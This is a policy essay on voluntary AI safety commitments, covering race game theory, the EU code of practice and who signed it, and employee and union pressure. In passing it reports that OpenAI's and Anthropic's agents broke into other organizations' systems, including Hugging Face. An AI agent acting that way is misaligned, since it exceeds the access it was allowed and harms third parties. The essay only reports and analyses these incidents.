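A delay harms a developer more if a competitor can use it to get ahead. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how this could lead to a race to the bottom. One developer cuts its safety work to move faster and improves its chance of finishing first. Its rivals then cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

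Whether a promise can stop this depends on what each developer would do if it trusted the other to hold back. The table uses Farrell and Rabin's payoffs for two games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Their players are two hunters in the first and two colleagues sharing a job in the second, but the payoffs apply equally well to two AI developers, A and B. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

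| What the developers do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 9, 9 | 7, 7 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 8 | 5, 8 |
| A races, B holds back | 8, 0 | 8, 5 |
| Both race | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |

In the stag hunt, developers A and B each prefer to hold back, but only if the other does too. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 9 from holding back too and 8 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from holding back and 7 from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

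Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperating. Let p now stand for A's confidence that B will hold back. A should hold back if

p × (both hold back) + (1 − p) × (only A holds back) > p × (only A races) + (1 − p) × (both race)

With the stag hunt numbers, this becomes 9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), so A needs to be more than 87.5% confident that its rival will hold back. That is a lot of confidence to place in a rival's promise, even though both developers want the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence is enough, because holding back always leaves A one point worse off.

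Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make the condition for restraint easier to meet: more trust, a bigger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a developer that holds back alone, a smaller prize for racing alone, and a worse outcome if everyone races. Reducing the loss from holding back alone can make a large difference. If A's payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt rises from 0 to 4, A needs to be only 75% confident.

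A conditional promise can reduce that loss. If A promises to pause only as long as B does, A can restart when it finds that B has resumed work, and it loses a few weeks instead of its place in the market. OpenAI made a different conditional promise in 2018. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it, though OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

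Two conditional promises can also leave both developers waiting for the other to go first. A joint promise solves this if it sets a common starting date and lets each developer see whether the other has stopped. An evaluator that works inside both companies, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle confirm to each that the other has stopped, without revealing trade secrets.

Economists disagree about how much talk alone would help in the stag hunt. If A thinks B believes its promise to hold back, A will want to keep it. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that A would want B to believe the promise even if A planned to race, since A scores 8 by racing against a trusting rival and only 7 against a suspicious one. Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal. They think talk can't solve the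 prisoner's dilemma, because neither side has any reason to keep its promise. A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve it, but someone would have to impose it.

This makes it hard to interpret Altman and Musk's support for Amodei's call to slow down. They may be in a stag hunt and sincerely willing to slow down together. But developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also want their rivals to slow down, so they might make the same statements.

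Real races don't fit either game exactly. Companies invest in safety by degrees, can cut corners without realizing it, and may not know whether a rival is keeping an agreement, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that being first may be worth less than their argument assumes, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Repeated interaction should make cooperation easier, since a developer that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. But a company that could get years ahead with one breakthrough may not fear retaliation.

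### A model of promises in an AI race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add promises to a mathematical model of such a race. Two teams compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, s. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

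When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on that probability and on s, the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. Below 1 − 1/s, the two teams do better if both are unsafe. Above 1 − 1/(3s), even selfish teams end up choosing safety. In between, both would be better off safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. If s is 1.5, this middle range runs from about 33% to 78%.

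Han and colleagues then let the teams make a promise before they start. The agreement stands only if both accept it, and a team that refuses can take risks without punishment. If a team accepts and then acts unsafely, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does this also loses some speed. To see which strategies last, the researchers simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

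In the lower part of the middle range, the winning strategy is to sign, behave safely with other signatories and punish any that cheat. Players who use it take risks when a partner refuses to sign, so nobody can exploit their caution by refusing. Unsafe behaviour is less common in this range than when players can punish but can't make agreements. But some players who sign and then break their word can survive if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

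Teams in this model choose whether to make a promise but can be punished for breaking it, so the results don't support relying on pledges without penalties. The model also assumes that a team can see its partner cheating and slow it down. An AI developer has few lawful ways to slow a competitor, and it may not know what that competitor skipped. Han and colleagues suggest punishing cheats through legal contracts or their public reputation, which would make the model more like a contract with penalties than the White House accord.

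A more serious problem is that in the model, the unsafe team loses its own gains in a disaster but harms nobody else. This is why a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking for speed. If the disaster were an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, most of the victims would have no share in the prize. Including their losses would make safety the better choice for society at much lower probabilities of disaster, but the teams would be just as tempted to race.

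### The threat of a law

A company may also keep its promise in order to avoid a stricter law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models polluters that join voluntary agreements because the alternative is legislation. As an invented example, suppose a law on AI audits would cost a developer $400 million and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $200 million. A voluntary programme that costs $150 million and removes the threat would be cheaper. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, its expected cost is only $40 million, and the developer would rather take the risk.

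The threat of legislation explains why a company makes a promise better than why it keeps one. Legislators may lose interest soon after the signing, and the environmental experiments suggest that the public may too. By then the developer has what it wanted and could let the programme lapse. The threat encourages compliance only if legislators keep watching and could quickly revive the bill. It also loses its force where the law has already passed, as the safety audit law has in Illinois.

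Companies can also influence the threat of legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) models the probability of a law as a result of the political contest over it. A developer that can lower the chance of a law from 50% to 10% by lobbying may find this cheaper than keeping its safety promises. It has more reason to keep them if its lobbying is likely to fail.

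If a law would apply to the whole industry, each company would also like the others to do the work of preventing it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint target for cutting emissions or face a tax. In the model, some companies still have a reason to take part even though others benefit without contributing. This is encouraging for emissions, because a few companies can make deeper cuts to cover for the rest. AI developers often can't cover for each other's safety failures in this way. If six developers test carefully and a seventh releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the six can't compensate by testing twice as much.

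Companies can respond to the threat of a law without negotiating an agreement. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled companies that act on their own to pre-empt a law or weaken it. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add activists who can boycott a company. If there is no regulator, activists boycott to make the company regulate itself. When a regulator is present, the company regulates itself to prevent public rules, and activists continue the boycott to make those rules more likely. It may therefore be rational for a campaigner to reject an AI company's new promise, because accepting it could mean losing the chance of a better law.

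For AI, these models probably assume too much about what legislators know. Regulators can measure what comes out of a chimney, but they may not find out that a developer has shortened its safety tests until something goes wrong. Threatening to legislate if companies break their promises won't work well when legislators can't tell that a promise has been broken.

### Clubs that can expel members

An industry can also create its own penalty by forming a club. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary programmes as clubs whose members accept costly rules and in return share a good reputation that outsiders can't claim. Expelled members lose that reputation, which adds to L in the formula. If membership brings a developer $300 million of business a year, the threat of losing that business could make it keep its promise without any court.

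An industry club can hold its members to their promises only if membership is valuable and the club inspects members and is willing to expel them. Askell and colleagues point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear programme and impose meaningful sanctions. If so, one of the best examples of industry self-regulation depends partly on outside enforcement.

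AI developers would find such a club hard to run. It would have only a few large members, so expelling one would leave a big part of the industry outside the club's rules, and the others might prefer to forgive the offender. Customers choose models largely for their abilities and price, so they may not care whether the developer belongs. The club could make membership worth more by persuading insurers to charge members less or large customers to buy only from members. The White House accord has no procedure for expelling a company, and a company that left would mainly lose its place at the signatories' meetings on standards.

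## Why do some companies and governments refuse to sign?

Some of the most important AI developers and governments have stayed out of commitments that others accepted, often for very different reasons. Meta rejected the European Union's code of practice because it thought the code went too far, while Britain rejected a summit declaration partly because it thought the text did too little.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

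The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the best case to study because any company with a suitable model can sign it and the list of signatories is public. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the binding AI Act.

Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The code has a chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most advanced models.

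The Act states these duties in general terms. Technical standards would normally supply the detail, but they can take three years or more, so the code supplies it in the meantime, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide on a website about the Act. For example, the Act requires documentation, and the code provides a form for it. The think tank interface adds that the code shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, which makes it worth reading even for a company that won't sign.

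To sign the code, a company only has to complete a form and email it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can then prove that it complies with the AI Act by following the code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this "streamlined compliance". Until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith.

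A company that doesn't sign has to show in its own way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. For example, if the code calls for outside experts to test a model and a company uses only its own staff, it would have to explain why those tests still satisfy the Act. Non-signatories may also get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

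The EU's code of practice is voluntary only as a way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign the code still has every duty in the Act, whereas one that refuses the White House accord has no duties under it.

### Who signed, and why Meta didn't

In early September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

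Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The list is now shorter, but it still includes all the large developers named in the article.

Meta announced its refusal eight days after the code came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that this over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies that build on it (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Some European chief executives had raised similar concerns.

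Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is a coherent reason not to sign. Meta can comply with the Act without adopting the measures it considers excessive, and defend that choice to the AI Office. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign creates uncertainty too. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at William Fry thought the code left key questions unanswered, but a company that doesn't sign has to guess which alternatives the AI Office will accept. Meta may have preferred that risk to endorsing measures that a regulator or copyright owner could later quote against it, though this is speculation.

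Meta was also known for releasing its model weights, which makes it harder to control what people do with a model. That can't fully explain its refusal, since Mistral also releases weights and signed.

Meta does not object to every European code. In July 2026 its head of European public policy announced that it would sign a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) notes that Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024, so this signature probably required much less change. More than 180 organizations signed that code, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

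xAI was more selective. In a statement that The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes, it said it supported AI safety but called other requirements in the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Outsiders learn more from this partial signature than from Meta's refusal, because they can see which chapters xAI rejected and which one it can no longer disown.

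Companies sometimes sign despite disliking the rules. Google signed the whole code while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Google and Meta may have disagreed more about whether signing was worthwhile than about the text.

Refusing to sign, or threatening to refuse, can also be a bargaining tactic. Tech Policy Press argued that some people in the EU were judging the code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which companies could exploit by withholding their signatures. A company could in principle use the threat to get a weaker text and then still refuse to sign.

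### What happened after enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. These powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories.

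The most advanced developers can't avoid the Act's duties by publishing their models' weights either. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, explains that the Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model, in September without having decided whether to publish the weights.

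Signatories had reason to prepare for enforcement. Two days before it began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be the better one because his firm represents model providers.

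According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

At first the Commission didn't name the recipients. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

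So far, what companies did seems to have mattered more than whether they signed. OpenAI and Anthropic received questions because their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The 30 or more companies in the second group could probably have avoided receiving letters by publishing a summary or talking to the AI Office, without signing anything. Signing may still have brought benefits that outsiders can't see, such as shorter questionnaires. Finding out would require comparing what the AI Office asked similar signatories and non-signatories.

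The known measures are all requests for information, which is a mild start. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear how far it covers the Hugging Face attack. If the AI Office can't check what signatories tell it, signing the code could come to mean as little as signing an ordinary pledge.

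### Two governments that refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

Some governments also refuse to sign non-binding declarations. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons.

The American government did not explain its refusal in detail at the time, but Vice President JD Vance made its attitude clear in his speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The government feared that statements like the summit's would lead to regulation.

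Britain said it didn't sign because the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. It agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Some critics suspected that the government simply wanted to stay close to President Trump, which Downing Street denied.

A year later both governments endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organizations endorsed it, including China. The declaration was about spreading the benefits of AI, and it included voluntary initiatives on access, skills and trustworthy systems but no binding rules. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His statement was consistent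 with the endorsement, because Washington was willing to sign a declaration that it didn't expect to lead to international rules.

Britain's position is harder to follow. It found the Paris text too vague but signed the New Delhi one, which it had little reason to find much better. It may have found the later wording on security acceptable, or decided that being one of two countries that refused to sign in Paris had harmed it more than signing a weak text would. Its reasons in Paris may also have been partly diplomatic, as the critics suspected.

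Several frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made their own commitments in New Delhi alongside Indian companies such as Sarvam. They promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to improve model testing in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful, but they are much easier to accept than the Seoul promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous.

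The United States was still resisting international rules that autumn. Uuk reports that Virkkunen acknowledged this but promised to keep seeking an agreement, and that the EU backed a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety.

### Who was missing, and who was invited?

A developer abstains only if it was free to sign. The table shows how much that matters for the main commitments.

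| Commitment | Important developers missing | Could they have signed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers | The White House chose the companies, and there was no open call |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Unclear, though Zhipu's signature shows that Chinese companies could take part |
| EU code, 2025 | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with xAI signing in part | Yes, the code is open to any provider of a general-purpose model |
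| White House accord, 2026 | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | Microsoft and Amazon attended, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign; all six signatories are American |

The EU code is the only commitment for which we can confidently say that the missing companies chose not to sign. It would be unfair to blame DeepSeek for not signing the 2023 commitments, because it was founded that summer and had no obvious way to join.

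In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. These address some of the same topics as the Western pledges, such as red-teaming and transparency. DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul list is therefore poor evidence that it refuses to make safety promises, though its domestic promises are just as hard for outsiders to check.

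### How to tell one motive from another

Companies can give the same public explanation for refusing to sign whether they dislike the text, fear a lawsuit or don't want to change their behaviour. Their actions elsewhere are often better evidence of their motives.

| Possible reason for refusing | What one would expect to see if it is the real reason | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| The text is too strict | The company accepts a narrower text, or part of this one | xAI and the safety chapter |
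| The text is too weak | The refuser signs or publishes something stronger | Britain in Paris, before it signed in New Delhi |
| Signing is legally risky | The company follows most of the measures without signing | Meta's stated reason, in part |
| The forum is the wrong one | The refuser makes similar promises somewhere else | Chinese developers' domestic commitments |
| The company may not do what the text requires | It accepts no similar duty anywhere, or says openly that it can't promise | No clear example |

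Meta fits the first row fairly well and could fit the third. It signed the Seoul commitments, published a safety framework and later accepted the labelling code, so it is willing to make promises about AI. If it published a gap analysis showing that it already followed most of the code's safety measures, its argument about legal uncertainty would be much more convincing.

Companies rarely refuse to sign a text for being too weak, perhaps because they can sign it and still do more than it requires. Refusing for that reason makes more sense for a government, whose signature gives a weak text authority, or for campaigners who don't want to lend their name to the process.

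Competition can also discourage signing. A developer willing to follow the code might still not want the extra work if a rival stays out. The Act weakens this excuse in Europe because it binds rivals whether or not they sign.

### Is refusing more honest than signing and doing nothing?

Suppose two developers doubt that they can get an outside audit done within a year. Developer A promises one anyway, while developer B refuses and says why, which is more honest. For that year, customers and legislators who believe A are worse informed than those who listen to B, and they may also press less hard for a law, as people did after reading about modest environmental promises.

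After the deadline, however, A's signature becomes useful. If A hasn't had an audit, anyone can point to the promise and the date. B has broken no promise, so critics can only say that it ought to have had an audit. An empty signature therefore misleads people at first, and they can hold it against the company later only if the promise has a deadline and somebody checks whether it was kept.

Z.ai's signature on the Seoul commitments gave people a false expectation that it would publish a safety framework, but critics can accuse the company of a breach only because it signed. British parliamentarians relied on the same commitments when they challenged Google over its late safety report, and their case would have been much weaker if Google had refused to sign.

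In Europe, refusing to sign the code of practice has less effect because the AI Act still applies. The AI Office can even use the code to judge a company that rejected it, through a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the code's. Meta refused to sign, but it will still have to answer questions based on the code.

Signing can also be a poor guide to whether a company does what the law requires. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Nearly all the large Western developers had signed by then, so some of the hesitant ones were probably signatories. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* also found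 major developers slow to publish these summaries, while Hugging Face, which isn't on the list of signatories, had already published detailed ones.

Refusing to sign can be defended as honest only if the company is candid about its reasons and about what it will do instead. Meta and xAI said the code was wrong, not that they might be unable to keep the promises in it. Anthropic came closest to an honest admission of that kind when it withdrew its pledge to pause, but by then people had relied on the pledge for more than two years.

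## How do employees, campaigners and other affected groups respond?

Most people affected by a voluntary commitment are never able to sign it. Employees, campaigners, creators and people who live near data centres can still endorse it, bargain for something stronger, walk out of the talks that produce it, or oppose it publicly, as critics of the White House accord did. How much they gain depends largely on what a company or government would lose without their cooperation.

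### An endorsement from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

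According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the employees who signed the call wanted the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. One such tool might let a government confirm that a data centre abroad had stopped training a model. The employees were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

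OpenAI backed the employees. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company accepted that the world may one day need to pace AI progress and offered to work with the government and other labs on the tools for doing so. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

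Companies could easily endorse this letter because most of the work would fall to the government. But it made sense for the employees to target the government, since pressing their own employer would not restrain its rivals.

The heads of two companies responded warmly to the signatories, but the White House accord, signed two months later, contained nothing about slowing down. The signatories had not threatened to do anything if nobody acted. Developers compete hard for researchers, so a group of more than a thousand researchers could have set a condition, such as working only on models with agreed safeguards.

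### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google employees had used that kind of leverage in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Google did not renew the contract. Google also promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

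The employees were in a strong position because Google needed engineers who were hard to replace, many of them had joined because of its ideals, and Maven was a small contract by Google's standards. But they won only a promise that Google wrote itself, posted on its website and could delete without asking anyone.

Google removed the passage headed "applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, noted that Google didn't highlight the change in its blog post on responsible AI that week. In the post, Google said only that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. That is a reason to update a list of technologies, but it doesn't explain why weapons, which the passage had ruled out, had become acceptable.

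In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the deal rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology. The government would therefore decide what counts as appropriate oversight.

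More than 600 employees opposed the deal. Google went ahead with it anyway and said it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes it as a call to resist military pressure for looser restrictions.

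A petition probably had less influence in 2026 because companies risked more by refusing the Pentagon. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Employees who wanted to quit in protest also had fewer places to go, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted comparable contracts.

Staff at Google DeepMind in London tried to form a union. They wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds and stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In a vote of DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed the bid, though union members are more likely than other staff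 to support one.

On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on recognition. The union side complained that managers had treated the talks as "box-ticking", while Google said it had acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google would be legally required to respect the result of a ballot. As of 1 December, the vote was still to come (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

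Even if the unions win, they may not be able to get the weapons pledge back. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits their influence to matters such as working conditions. Those arguably include a right to refuse a project, but they don't include Google's choice of customers. If an engineer used that right to avoid working on a targeting system, Google could give the job to someone else. The right would restrain Google only if so many people used it that the work couldn't go ahead.

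### What the Hollywood strikes won

American screenwriters already had a union, and their contract came up for renewal in 2023. The union, the Writers Guild of America, proposed barring studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from training AI on writers' work. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers went on strike for 148 days.

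Under the contract that ended the strike, AI-generated text can't count as a writer's source material, so a studio can't give a writer a chatbot's draft and pay her less for adapting it. A studio can't require a writer to use AI, and it must tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. The writers also wanted a ban on training AI on their scripts, but the contract only reserves the guild's right to argue that such training is unlawful.

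Film and television actors struck for 118 days that year. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of an actor's face or voice. A studio must get the actor's consent and give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the studio makes a replica during a job and uses it in place of the actor, it generally has to pay her for the days she would have worked. Some actors thought the rules were too weak, because the contract lets studios create entirely artificial performers after notifying the union and giving it a chance to bargain.

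Later bargaining extended these protections. Video-game performers, who work under a separate contract, went on strike in July 2024 and ratified a new contract a year later. It contains consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent during a strike, so they can stop companies from using their replicas to make new material.

The unions had leverage because studios couldn't make most films or shows without their members. A writer whose studio hides its use of AI can ask her union to start arbitration under the contract. But the terms bind studios rather than AI developers, and they are temporary. The 2023 contracts expired in May and June 2026, so both unions had to negotiate over AI again.

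### Walking out of the talks

Campaigners can rarely stop a company's work, but they can refuse to endorse its promises. British health groups did this in 2011 over a government pledge on alcohol, and American privacy groups did it in 2015 over facial recognition.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, opened talks between companies and privacy advocates in February 2014. Its aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for commercial facial recognition, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. After 16 months, nine advocates left the talks together, including representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

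In their joint statement, which EFF (2015) published, the advocates wrote that industry representatives couldn't agree on a single concrete situation in which a company should need someone's permission. The representatives rejected even what the advocates considered a bare minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name.

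Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America thought the talks could never have worked, because companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might limit their business. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015), she recalled that her organization had ultimately refused to support an earlier NTIA code on privacy notices in mobile apps, because the notices could mislead people into thinking that companies shared less of their data than they did.

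Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, another of the nine, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only if a customer opted in. The trade associations were therefore defending a weaker position than their own members' practice. An association has to satisfy its least careful members too, which may be a reason to negotiate with companies one at a time.

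The NTIA argued that privacy advocates should stay, saying they had made "substantial, constructive contributions" and that the process worked best with everyone involved, according to Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015). The remaining participants finished a three-page document without them in June 2016. It encourages companies to "consider" issues such as whether people have enrolled voluntarily, but never recommends asking for consent. The Consumer Federation of America said in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the document did not deserve the name "best practices".

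If the advocates had stayed, they might have won smaller improvements, such as a right to delete one's facial data. They were unlikely to win a consent rule, because industry representatives had already refused one while the advocates were taking part. Leaving kept their names off a weak text and let them use it as an argument for legislation. Congress did not pass a law on the subject in the following years.

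Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to influence how companies behaved, and resigned in October 2020 after about a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had founded the forum in 2016. Access Now said in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the Partnership had taken no position on one.

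The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry takes time and that the organization had been running programmes for only two years. She said its work on fairness and transparency had already influenced some companies but declined to name them, so outsiders could not check the best argument for staying in the Partnership.

The ACLU and EFF, which had walked out of the NTIA talks in 2015, were still members of the Partnership in 2020 while they campaigned outside it for bans on facial recognition. These choices are consistent, because the NTIA talks were meant to produce a code that would carry the participants' authority, whereas members of a discussion forum can still oppose each other in public. Staying in such a forum is reasonable as long as the group has the time and nobody can present its membership as approval.

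### Warnings from employees

Employees who leave have something that campaigners usually lack, which is knowledge of what the company did. This is especially valuable for safety promises that outsiders can't verify. Suppose 20 employees know that a developer skipped a test it had promised. If each has an independent 5% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one will do so is

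1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If fear of a lawsuit cuts each person's chance of speaking out to 1%, the chance that at least one of them does falls to about 18%. A contract that silences staff can therefore make a broken promise much easier to hide.

In June 2024, 13 current and former AI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for protection from retaliation for raising concerns about AI risks. Dataconomy (2024) counted 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. They argued that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems. A few weeks earlier, the press had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

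The letter's signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but it led to no joint commitment from the companies. A 2025 California law provides some of the protection the signatories wanted by prohibiting large frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

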